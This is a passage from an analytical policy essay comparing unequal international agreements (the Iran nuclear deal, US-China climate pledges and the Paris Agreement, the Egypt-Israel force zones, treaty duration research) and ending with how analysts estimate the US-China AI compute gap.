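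Iran rejects the result. Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that Iran's UN ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, considered Resolution 2231 to have ended on 18 October 2025, with no further legal effect. Russia takes the same view. In September 2026 it told the Security Council that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia and China then vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it. This time the Council needed a positive decision, so the veto helped Iran. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, says the vote revived their argument that the UN measures had gone for good. The sanctions remain in force, according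 to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026), though Russia and China do not recognise them.

### Failed or never tested?

The Security Council did let two smaller restrictions in Resolution 2231 expire, as it had promised Iran. The UN arms embargo lapsed in October 2020, despite a US attempt to extend it that won only one other vote in the Council. The UN's missile restrictions lapsed in October 2023.

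No cap on centrifuges, enrichment or uranium expired while Iran and the United States were both observing the deal. Critics had predicted that Iran would comply until the caps expired and then quickly expand its nuclear program. Defenders had hoped that ten or fifteen years of inspections would build trust. Neither view was tested. Iran's later enrichment to 60 percent shows that it was willing to come close to weapons grade under pressure, but it is poor evidence of what Iran would have done in 2031 if it had normal trade to lose.

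The expiry dates helped persuade Iran to accept unequal limits, which it kept to for more than three years, but they failed to hold American support. President Barack Obama made the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty because he had no prospect of winning the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. His successor could therefore leave without asking Congress. Permanent caps might have won over some senators, but Iran would probably have refused them.

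### War and new negotiations

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened talks with Iran that April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites nine days later. These strikes halted uranium enrichment to near weapons grade, but materials and technology Iran would need for a bomb survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). On 28 February 2026, while talks were again under way, the United States and Israel attacked on a larger scale. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in mid-June.

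The memorandum again postponed the question of enrichment. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarises the version released by Iran's state news agency. In that version, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop or buy nuclear weapons. The two governments would deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. They would discuss enrichment within a framework still to be agreed, and until then Iran would leave its programme as it was.

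Each side also had its own account of the memorandum. The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) quoted a senior American official as saying it would "commit the Iranians to destroying the nuclear dust", although diluting the uranium on site would leave it in Iran. The text in Reuters' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026) commits the United States to end all sanctions on a schedule in the final deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the memorandum itself would only waive them.

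Expiry dates also appeared in a later framework, described in Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026), which would have required Iran to stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its nuclear facilities. These terms were far stricter than the 2015 deal, which let Iran enrich throughout, but the enrichment ban was still temporary, even after eight years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns. The report supports the older argument that Iran would not sign a permanent limit, although neither government adopted the framework in the memorandum.

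### A shared enrichment plant

The 2025 talks had produced another idea, a consortium in which Iran and its Arab neighbours would jointly own an enrichment plant and share the fuel. This is pooling, the method Schuman used for coal and steel. A rule that applied to every member would not single out Iran, so it would not need an expiry date to be acceptable. Foreign partners working at the plant could also notice if anyone diverted uranium. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have enriched uranium together since the 1970s through the company Urenco.

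The 2015 deal had included smaller partnerships. Russia was to help Iran make non-radioactive isotopes at Fordow with 348 centrifuges, and an international group would help rebuild the Arak research reactor, with Iran as "the owner and as the project manager".

Negotiators could not agree where the shared plant should be. Press reports in June 2025 described an American proposal under which Iran would eventually stop enriching on its own soil and rely on the consortium. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected it within days. Iranian officials were willing to join a consortium only if Iran could also keep enriching at home. They had some reason to distrust foreign plants, since Iran had invested in a French-led enrichment company in the 1970s and never received its fuel. But if the plant were in Iran, a future government could expel the partners and keep the centrifuges. Pooling would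 remove the formal inequality, but one side would still have to trust the other to host the plant.

The memorandum's 60-day deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August 2026 without one. In November, Iran's foreign ministry said that it had held no recent nuclear talks and had no plan to suspend or reduce enrichment (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not go abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). The stockpile was the main obstacle, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). On 6 December, Iranian state media quoted an interview in which Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" but that the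 United States must first earn Iran's trust (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

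## US and Chinese climate pledges: self-set targets in a common form

The Iran negotiators bargained over every number in their deal. Climate negotiators did the same in the 1990s, but the US Senate never approved the treaty they produced. In 2014 the United States and China instead each set their own target and published the two together.

In the naval talks, Japan, the lagging state, had demanded equal terms. In the climate talks, the United States demanded them, while China defended an openly unequal text because it placed the burden on richer countries.

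### Kyoto's two groups

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change listed the industrial countries in its Annex I and left China and the other developing countries off the list. The convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" means that every country should act, but richer countries with a longer history of pollution should do more. In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate new commitments for the Annex I countries alone.

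The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 gave nearly all of those countries a binding limit on their average emissions in 2008–2012. The American limit was 93 percent of the 1990 level, the European Union's 92 percent and Japan's 94 percent. Together the limits had to cut the group's emissions by at least 5 percent. Developing countries had no limits.

The US Senate had objected five months earlier in *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors. The resolution opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It passed 95 to 0, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. A newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) describes it as non-binding. As with the Jackson amendment of 1972, the Senate used it to warn the president what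 kind of treaty it would reject.

The senators would have accepted different targets for China and the United States, as long as both countries were bound in the same years. A commitment to "limit or reduce" emissions would have been enough, so China could have promised only to slow the growth of its emissions. The senators also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

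President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says this happened because the protocol violated the resolution. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. American emissions had already risen well above the 1990 level, so the cut would have been expensive even if China had accepted one too.

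Kyoto's division of countries also became outdated. China's share of world emissions grew from 9 percent in 1990 to 27 percent in 2024, according to *China's 2035 climate pledge* (2025), a paper from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS). China remained outside Annex I throughout.

### The joint announcement of 2014

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The table lists the two pledges in the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014).

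| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Cut emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025 | Reach a peak in emissions around 2030 |
| Gases | All greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide only |
| Level of emissions allowed | Fixed by the 2005 baseline | Not stated |
| "Best efforts" | To reach the full 28 percent | To peak early |
| Second target | None | About 20 percent of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |

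The United States promised a cut within eleven years, while China could let its emissions grow for about sixteen. The wording was much more equal than the targets. Each government "intends" to reach its target and promises "best efforts" to do somewhat better. The American version of the text names the United States first when it mentions both countries. The Chinese version, which China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) printed in full, names China first.

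The two governments could also disagree about which country polluted more. China Daily put China's share of world emissions at 29 percent and the American share at 16 percent, which made China the larger polluter in total. But China had more than four times as many people, so by the same figures the average American accounted for over twice as much as the average Chinese person. A negotiated ratio would have forced the governments to choose between total and per-person emissions, but self-set targets let them avoid that choice.

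The announcement kept the principle of differentiated responsibilities, a concession to China, and added the words "in light of different national circumstances", a concession to the United States. The added words would let a country's duties grow with its economy, which a fixed list of countries did not allow.

American critics objected even though the two countries' pledges took the same form. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader and a co-sponsor of Byrd–Hagel, called the announcement an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). But the Senate had no vote on it because it was not a treaty.

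### What each party owes under the Paris Agreement

In December 2015 the Paris Agreement extended this method to nearly every country. Each party submits a *nationally determined contribution*, a climate pledge whose content it chooses without needing any other party's approval. The table lists the main duties in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the text published by the UN climate secretariat, and the verb that governs each one. In treaties, "shall" normally creates a legal obligation and "should" does not.

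| Duty | Who has it | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a pledge, and submit a new one every five years | Each party | "shall" |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge | All parties | "shall" |
| Make each pledge stronger than the last | Each party | "will" |
| Report emissions and progress | Each party | "shall" |
| Set a target that cuts total emissions across the economy | Developed countries | "should" |
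| Move towards such a target over time | Developing countries | "are encouraged to" |
| Give financial help to developing countries | Developed countries | "shall" |

The United States and China have the same legal duties to submit a pledge and report on it, apart from some flexibility in reporting for developing countries that need it. The remaining differences are mostly in provisions whose wording creates no legal duty. The exception is developed countries' duty to provide finance, but Article 9 of the Paris Agreement presents this as a continuation of existing obligations under the 1992 convention, which the US Senate had approved.

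No article obliges a party to achieve its pledge. A committee looks into compliance, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

### How "shall" became "should"

In the draft Paris Agreement that the French hosts handed out on the afternoon of 12 December 2015, Article 4.4 provided that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide cuts, while developing countries "should" continue enhancing their efforts. The American delegation noticed the difference in verbs and refused to accept it. In a briefing quoted in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (Lederman, 2015), Secretary of State John Kerry recalled saying, "We cannot do this and we will not do this."

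According to Lederman, a law professor, "shall" would have made the cuts a legal obligation, and the American delegates apparently thought that this would require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of both houses of Congress. Obama had no prospect of getting either. In October the State Department had told a senior senator that the United States was not seeking binding emissions targets. *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015) reports that the Obama administration also objected that the draft would restore the strict division between rich and poor countries.

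Kerry spoke with China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, near the stage. Shortly after 7 p.m., a clerk read out a list of typographical corrections that included the change from "shall" to "should". Minutes later, the French foreign minister declared the agreement adopted.

The American negotiator Todd Stern told Friedman that "shall" was a clerical error and "had never been in play at all". Gurdial Singh Nijar, who spoke for a group of developing countries, recalls in Raman and Chiew's *The Paris Agreement and the last-minute 'technical corrections'* that the French read the article to his group that morning with "shall" in it, and that the group accepted the text partly for that reason. He called the point a "super-redline". Both accounts may be accurate, since the drafters could have typed the word by mistake and Nijar's group could still have relied on it.

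The correction gave developed and developing countries the same verb, though Article 4.4 still sets different expectations for them. Xie praised the result as "fair and just". China could accept the change easily because its own duty was still non-binding, and it lost only a binding American duty that the Senate would probably have rejected.

### Membership without enforcement

Friedman reported that 187 countries had submitted pledges by the end of the Paris conference. Kyoto had set binding limits for fewer than 40. The rule for entry into force also helped, because it required 55 parties that together produced 55 percent of world emissions. No single country could block the agreement from taking effect, as India can with the nuclear test ban. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. The White House's *U.S.-China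 Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) described the two countries' leadership as a major contributor to the agreement. The White House had an interest in that view, but it is plausible because other governments had good reason to wait for the two largest emitters.

The targets were much too weak for the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Nicaragua's delegate, Paul Oquist, told the conference that the pledges would lead to 55 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, when a 2°C path allowed only 40 billion. The agreement doesn't assign responsibility for cutting the other 15 billion tonnes. Instead, the parties review their collective progress every five years and are supposed to take the findings into account in their next pledges.

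Binding targets had not worked much better. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin and withdrew before anyone could apply the rule. Daniel Bodansky, a legal scholar whom Lederman quotes, thinks nobody has yet shown whether legally binding terms make governments more likely to comply.

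### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

As with the Iran deal, Obama had joined without a Senate vote, so his successor could leave without one. President Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017. The agreement barred any party from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and required a further year's wait after notice, so the exit took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. In 2024 his government pledged to cut emissions to 61–66 percent below the 2005 level by 2035.

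Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. It took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States was therefore still a party throughout 2025, the target year of Obama's pledge. By outside estimates, its emissions that year were less than 20 percent below the 2005 level, well short of the promised 26 percent, but it faced no penalty.

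The withdrawal has made the outlook worse. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes a UN report from October 2026 that projects 2.6°C of warming this century if the remaining countries keep their pledges. Harlan puts that projection 0.3 degrees above a comparable estimate from the year before, while *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (Naharnet, 2026) puts the increase at only about 0.1 degrees.

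The other parties stayed after the United States left. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that 197 nations were represented at that November's UN climate summit in Turkey, the second in a row without an American delegation. The Washington naval treaty, by contrast, ended for all parties when one left. A self-set pledge does not depend on a rival's in the same way, although a government may still lose enthusiasm when a large competitor stops trying.

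### China's record and its 2035 target

China met one of its 2014 targets, a 20 percent non-fossil share of energy, five years early. Non-fossil sources supplied 21.7 percent of its energy in 2025, according to People's Daily's *China steps up efforts to combat climate change* (2026). Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) that Chinese targets are a "bottom line" that policymakers are certain they can meet. A government that chooses its own target can avoid missing it by setting it low.

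Until recently China's main target was for *carbon intensity*, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output. Such a target does not cap emissions. Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reports a planned 17 percent cut in intensity between 2025 and 2030. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year, it would be about 28 percent larger by 2030, and China could meet the target while its emissions rose by 6 percent.

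In November 2025, China submitted its first pledge to make an absolute cut in emissions. Its net emissions of all greenhouse gases are to be 7–10 percent below their peak by 2035. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Carbon Brief that this was a "big psychological jump" for a government used to slowing growth in emissions. China has moved, at least in form, towards the economy-wide cuts expected of developed countries under the Paris Agreement.

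China's pledged cut is small. Experts consulted by Carbon Brief thought China needed to cut emissions to at least 30 percent below their 2023 level to help hold warming to 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projects that the target will achieve little beyond existing policies, under which Chinese emissions would fall by 4–24 percent between 2025 and 2035.

China also did not name the year or the level of the peak. A 10 percent cut from a peak of 100 units would leave emissions at 90, but the same cut from a peak of 110 would leave them at 99. The think tank E3G warned that local authorities might treat the missing baseline as a "free pass" to pollute more until 2030. France and China had a similar incentive to finish their nuclear tests before the test ban.

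### When self-set pledges can work

Self-set pledges are useful only if each side can measure what the other has promised. The Paris Agreement requires every party to publish an inventory of its emissions using a common method, and outsiders can check much of the carbon dioxide figure against fuel use. The 2014 US pledge had a known baseline, so anyone could see in 2025 that the US had missed it. Nobody can yet say what level of emissions China's 2035 pledge allows.

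The method also works only if the pledges do not have to add up to a fixed total. Kyoto's limits did, so an easier target for one country meant a harder one for another, and governments had to argue openly about who deserved what. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can set a weak target without making any other country's target harder. The temperature goal implies a limit on total emissions, but the agreement does not require the pledges to add up to a total within that limit.

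A gap is tolerable for climate change because each tonne a country avoids reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. But with arms limits, a country that cuts its fleet may be less safe if its rival pledges too little. The states that declared their own troop ceilings in 1992 could accept this risk partly because the Cold War had just ended. Self-declared limits on AI compute would carry the same risk if each government cared mainly about its position relative to the other.

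## Why some of these arrangements lasted and others failed

The arrangements in the seven cases have lasted from just over two years to more than seventy. The table compares them, with separate rows for treaties in the same case that ended differently.

| Arrangement | Method | What was unequal | How long it held | First to leave or break it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Offset | Japan's battleship limit was 60 percent of the American one | 13 years (1923–1936) | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Japan would no longer accept a ratio |
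| SALT II | Equal ceiling with freedom to mix | The Soviet Union had to cut far more weapons | Observed for 7 years, never in force | United States dropped the limits in 1986 | Soviet violations |
| START I and New START | Equal ceiling with freedom to mix | Counting rules favoured American forces | 15 years each | Russia suspended New START in 2023 | American support for Ukraine |
| German weapons declaration | General rule aimed at one state | Only Germany renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 71 years so far, since 1990 under a new treaty | Nobody | None |
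| 1963 test ban | Uniform ban | Underground tests stayed legal for states able to carry them out | 63 years so far | Nobody has left | None |
| 1996 test ban | Uniform ban | Experienced states kept their test data | Never in force | Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 | The United States had never ratified |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Promise by the privileged | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | 56 years so far | Iraq broke it secretly in the 1980s, and North Korea left in 2003 | North Korea cited American threats |
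| Iran nuclear deal | Sunset | Only Iran's enrichment was capped | Intact for 2 years and 4 months | United States left in 2018 | Limits expired too soon and left out missiles and armed groups |
| Paris Agreement | Self-set pledge | China's emissions could grow while American ones fell | 10 years so far | United States left in 2020 and again in 2026 | Cost to the American economy and lighter demands on China |

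Japan was the only state under limits to leave because of the rank a treaty gave it. The United States abandoned three of the arrangements, and each time its government complained that another party was cheating or had got better terms. In the Iran deal, for example, the careful wording protected Iran's standing but offered nothing to American critics.

A treaty can also last because its limit requires states to give up little, as with the 1963 test ban. Similarly, Germany has had roughly 180,000 soldiers in recent years, about half of what its 1990 treaty allows.

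Violations do not always end a treaty. Egel and Vaynman write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that the Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. They argue that neither agreement collapsed as a result, and that the superpowers went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START I. Their argument is stronger for the ABM Treaty, which lasted until 2002, than for SALT II, because Reagan cited Soviet violations when he dropped SALT II's limits.

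### Five possible conditions

Giving a country's armed forces something useful in return for a limit should make officers resent it less, but it probably does more to get the limit accepted than to keep it in place. The freeze on Pacific fortifications helped Kato accept the naval ratio, but Japan rejected the ratio in 1934 while still valuing the freeze. West Germany's new army got American protection, and the limits on it lasted. Iran's armed forces gained less directly from the 2015 deal, since sanctions relief mainly helped trade and oil exports, but Iran complied until after the United States had left.

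Unequal limits should also last longer when the balance of power changes slowly. The equality between blocs in the CFE Treaty disappeared within about 18 months of signature, and Russia suspended its participation in 2007. The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles, which had made the 1972 freeze acceptable, began to shrink after two years. Germany is the main exception, because it grew from an occupied country into Western Europe's largest economy without breaking its limits. But its allies loosened those limits as it grew, and had lifted the last restrictions on its conventional weapons by the mid-1980s. A treaty can apparently survive a large change in power if the parties adjust its terms.

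Dates and measures help outsiders judge whether a government has kept a promise. In *Lopsided Arms Control* (2000), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American official, describes a promise that had neither. At the end of the Cold War, the American and Soviet leaders each promised to move their shorter-range nuclear weapons from active service into storage, but they agreed on no common standards or inspections. A Russian naval officer later told Gottemoeller that his navy had removed the warheads from its ships but still judged captains on how well their crews were trained to handle them. The US Navy had dropped that training. This is one officer's account, but it shows how two governments can both carry out a vague promise and end up with different forces.

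It is less clear that fixed dates and measurable targets make a treaty last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament article has neither, and almost every member has stayed. Later promises with dates had mixed results. A date can also bring on a crisis, as it did in 2025 when the snapback power to restore UN sanctions on Iran was about to expire.

There is little evidence that boasting by the leading state's politicians has destroyed a treaty. Rouhani and Kerry's public dispute over enrichment in 2013 did not prevent a full agreement two years later. Some boasting is hard to avoid, because the leading state's government must persuade its legislature that it got a good deal. In these cases, politicians who said their country had got a bad deal did more damage. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* studies negotiations by governments that may lose the next election, and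 uses the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal as examples of agreements that a successor may not honour.

The fifth condition, that the limited state helped write the rule, fits more of the cases. Germany had almost no say in the Treaty of Versailles and repudiated its arms limits, but it later kept the promises Adenauer worded himself. Iran presented the 2015 limits as its own plan and observed them for more than three years. China chose its 2014 energy target and met it early. India failed to get its changes into the 1996 test ban and refused to sign.

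Authorship may not be why an arrangement lasts, however. A government with enough influence to shape a rule can also keep out the terms that would hurt it most. Authorship also does not bind later leaders, as Kato's successors in the Japanese navy showed.

What a state stood to lose by leaving explains these cases at least as well as any of the five conditions. West Germany would have risked losing American troops, and many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have risked a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States could leave the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement without losing anything its government valued highly at the time. This explanation can become circular, though, because any state that left must have found the losses acceptable. It is useful only if evidence from before the decision shows what the state stood to lose, as Kennedy's 1962 warning about withdrawing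 troops does for West Germany.

### The force zones of the Egypt–Israel treaty

Egypt and Israel have kept their peace treaty for 47 years, although its limits on their forces are very unequal. Israel captured Egypt's Sinai Peninsula in 1967 and agreed in March 1979 to return it. Article IV of the *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (United Nations, 1979) provides for security arrangements "on the basis of reciprocity", including zones of limited forces in both countries. An annex puts three of the four zones in Egypt. The treaty shows the zones on a map but doesn't give their widths, so the table uses common estimates for the northern part of the border region.

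| Zone | Location | Approximate width | Maximum soldiers | Main weapons allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, from the Suez Canal | 60 km | 22,000 Egyptian | 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces, 480 armoured vehicles |
| B | Central Sinai | 110 km | 4,000 Egyptian border troops | Light weapons, wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | 30 km | No Egyptian soldiers, only civil police and an international force | Light weapons for the police |
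| D | Israel, along the border | 3–4 km | 4,000 Israeli | 180 armoured vehicles, no tanks or artillery |

The Egyptian zones cover the whole Sinai peninsula, which is nearly three times the size of Israel, and together they are roughly fifty times as wide as the Israeli zone. Israel may keep 4,000 soldiers beside the border, while Egypt may keep none on its side. The treaty's wording makes the arrangement look more balanced by pairing Zone A with Zone D. Egypt and Israel may fly combat aircraft only over "Zones A and D, respectively", and the same pairing applies to early warning systems, although the limit is 22,000 soldiers in Zone A and 4,000 in Zone D.

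Israel had a geographical argument for the difference, much as the United States did in the naval talks. A zone 200 km deep on its side would have covered most of the country. Egypt also got a large offset. Israel had to remove all its soldiers and civilians from Sinai within three years, and the United States has long given Egypt's armed forces about $1.3 billion a year. The treaty meets several of the conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. It gave the Egyptian military something valuable, set dates for the Israeli withdrawal, and came out of talks in which Egypt participated fully.

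Under Article IV of the Egypt-Israel peace treaty, either party may ask for a review of the security arrangements, but both must agree to any change. The zones have stayed the same, but the two governments have agreed to larger Egyptian forces inside them. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, it accepted 750 Egyptian border guards on the Gaza border, in Zone C, and in 2021 it agreed to more around the border town of Rafah. Israel also let Egypt send troops and heavy weapons to fight Islamist militants in Sinai. In 2018 Egypt's chief of staff put the force there at about 42,000 soldiers, while the annex allows 26,000. Without these agreements, Egypt would have had to choose between fighting the militants and keeping the treaty.

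Changes by consent depend on good relations, and relations between Egypt and Israel have worsened. The Jerusalem Post's *Egyptian president says Benjamin Netanyahu questioned need for military expansion* reports that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi denied that Egypt's military build-up was directed against Israel. In October 2026 the Israeli finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, warned that Israel would seize Sinai if Egypt attacked. Sisi replied that Egypt had no territorial ambitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026).

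### Limited duration and renegotiation

Egypt and Israel gave their treaty no end date and have adjusted it since. Many other agreements expire after a fixed term, so the parties must renegotiate if they want to continue. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied this choice in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), using a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its terms, so that neither judgement would influence the other.

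More than half of the agreements had a fixed term. Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of a book on the project, reports fixed terms in over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. In the sample, 96 percent of agreements include some form of flexibility, such as an end date or a right to withdraw.

Koremenos argues that governments use fixed terms because they often can't predict who will gain most from an agreement, and a fixed term limits how long they have to live with a bad result. In a statistical test, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that fixed terms were more common when uncertainty was high and when governments were more averse to risk, and less common when a fixed term would be burdensome.

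The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how temporary limits can work between parties whose strength is changing. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand and wanted room to grow. Koremenos argues that they could agree only because the quotas were temporary. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 one. The naval powers also planned to renegotiate in 1935, but Britain and the United States would not give Japan the equal limit it wanted. An end date lets the lagging state ask for better terms, but cooperation continues only if the leading state will give up part of its share.

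A fixed term also makes an agreement quicker to reach, though it may make the agreement less durable. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Governments bargain harder over terms they may have to keep indefinitely.

Renegotiation is most useful when experience shows the parties how an agreement divides the gains. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that governments reopen investment treaties after learning about the treaties' legal and political consequences. In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, renegotiation is less attractive when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn less from them. Once American sanctions returned, the parties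 to the Iran deal could learn less about the agreement from its results.

Koremenos's results support the idea that expiry dates help get uncertain governments to sign, but they come mostly from agreements outside arms control. Her theory also leaves out domestic politics and takes each government's aims as given. So it can help explain why Iran wanted its limits to expire, but not why a new American president rejected the expiry dates his predecessor had accepted.

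### Three objections

Historians know much more about treaties that states signed than about proposals abandoned early, so careful wording can look more successful than it is. Koremenos devotes an appendix of her book to this problem. *The Continent of International Law* (2009), an earlier working paper, reports that 79 percent of 142 agreements gave the parties symmetric terms, as did 68 percent of the 25 security agreements. These figures show that formal equality is common in agreements that states reached, but not how many governments turned down texts that were just as equal.

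The seven cases include well-documented failures. Japan rejected Simon's face-saving formula in 1934, the French parliament rejected the Defence Community, and the Vienna troop talks never produced a treaty. In each case, at least one government disliked the substance too much for wording to help. Successful talks also provide evidence. At Vladivostok, for example, Ford refused unequal terms even though he saw military merit in them. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate because they were not chosen at random.

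A second objection is that states accept unequal terms out of material interest and would sign regardless of the wording. Egel and Vaynman point out that a weaker state may dislike an unequal agreement and still prefer it to the alternative. Their clearest example is the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany accepted to remain a sovereign country.

Material interest explains why most of these states wanted some agreement, but not why governments spent so much effort on words that left the military terms unchanged, or why Iran refused in 2026 to accept a sentence that added nothing to its legal duties. Mukherjee's work on rising powers gives other examples of governments that turned down beneficial rules for reasons of status. Leaders such as Kato and Ford may have been protecting their careers rather than their countries' honour, but they would still have needed wording they could defend at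 home. Versailles is a poor model for a lasting treaty, since Germany broke its limits as soon as it was strong enough.

The most worrying objection is that equal wording may do more harm than open inequality once people see through it, because a government that feels deceived has a new grievance on top of the old one. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one party when nobody knows at first which one. Each party stays until it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. By that logic, equal wording that hides an unequal agreement only delays a party's exit.

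But most of the governments in these cases knew the terms were unequal. Gorbachev knew that START I was lopsided, and Adenauer knew which country was "strategically exposed". They used the equal wording to defend the terms at home, so there was little deception to expose. Stating the inequality openly did not reliably work better, since Japan left a treaty that stated its lower rank in numbers.

The objection is much stronger when a treaty contains a promise, as those of 1919 and 1968 did. The Allies, and later the nuclear powers, did not follow through on disarmament, so critics could accuse them of breaking their word, which is a more serious charge than having more weapons. Secret terms carry a similar risk. If Ford had accepted Brezhnev's private letter in 1974 and it had leaked, his opponents could have accused him of deceiving Congress as well as accepting a lower number.

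## The US–China compute gap and the limits now proposed

The Vienna troop talks stalled because NATO and the Warsaw Pact could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. Negotiators trying to limit AI compute would face a similar problem, because the United States and China have no agreed count of their AI chips and outside estimates differ widely.

### Counting chips

To estimate total compute, analysts multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance and add up the results. They usually give the total in H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does, to compare chips of different generations. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) applies this method to chip production and finds that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is on course to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

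The result depends partly on the measure of performance. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. A thousand 910Cs therefore match about 760 H200s in processing power and 670 in memory bandwidth.

Counting the chips is harder than converting them. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. China also has smuggled chips, which don't appear in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If everything else in a 10 to 1 estimate were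 right, the uncertainty about smuggling alone would mean the true ratio could be between about 7 to 1 and 12 to 1.

Satellite images can help estimate the compute at the largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's biggest. It puts the campus's compute at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But images of a roof and cooling equipment do not show which chips are inside or who is using them.

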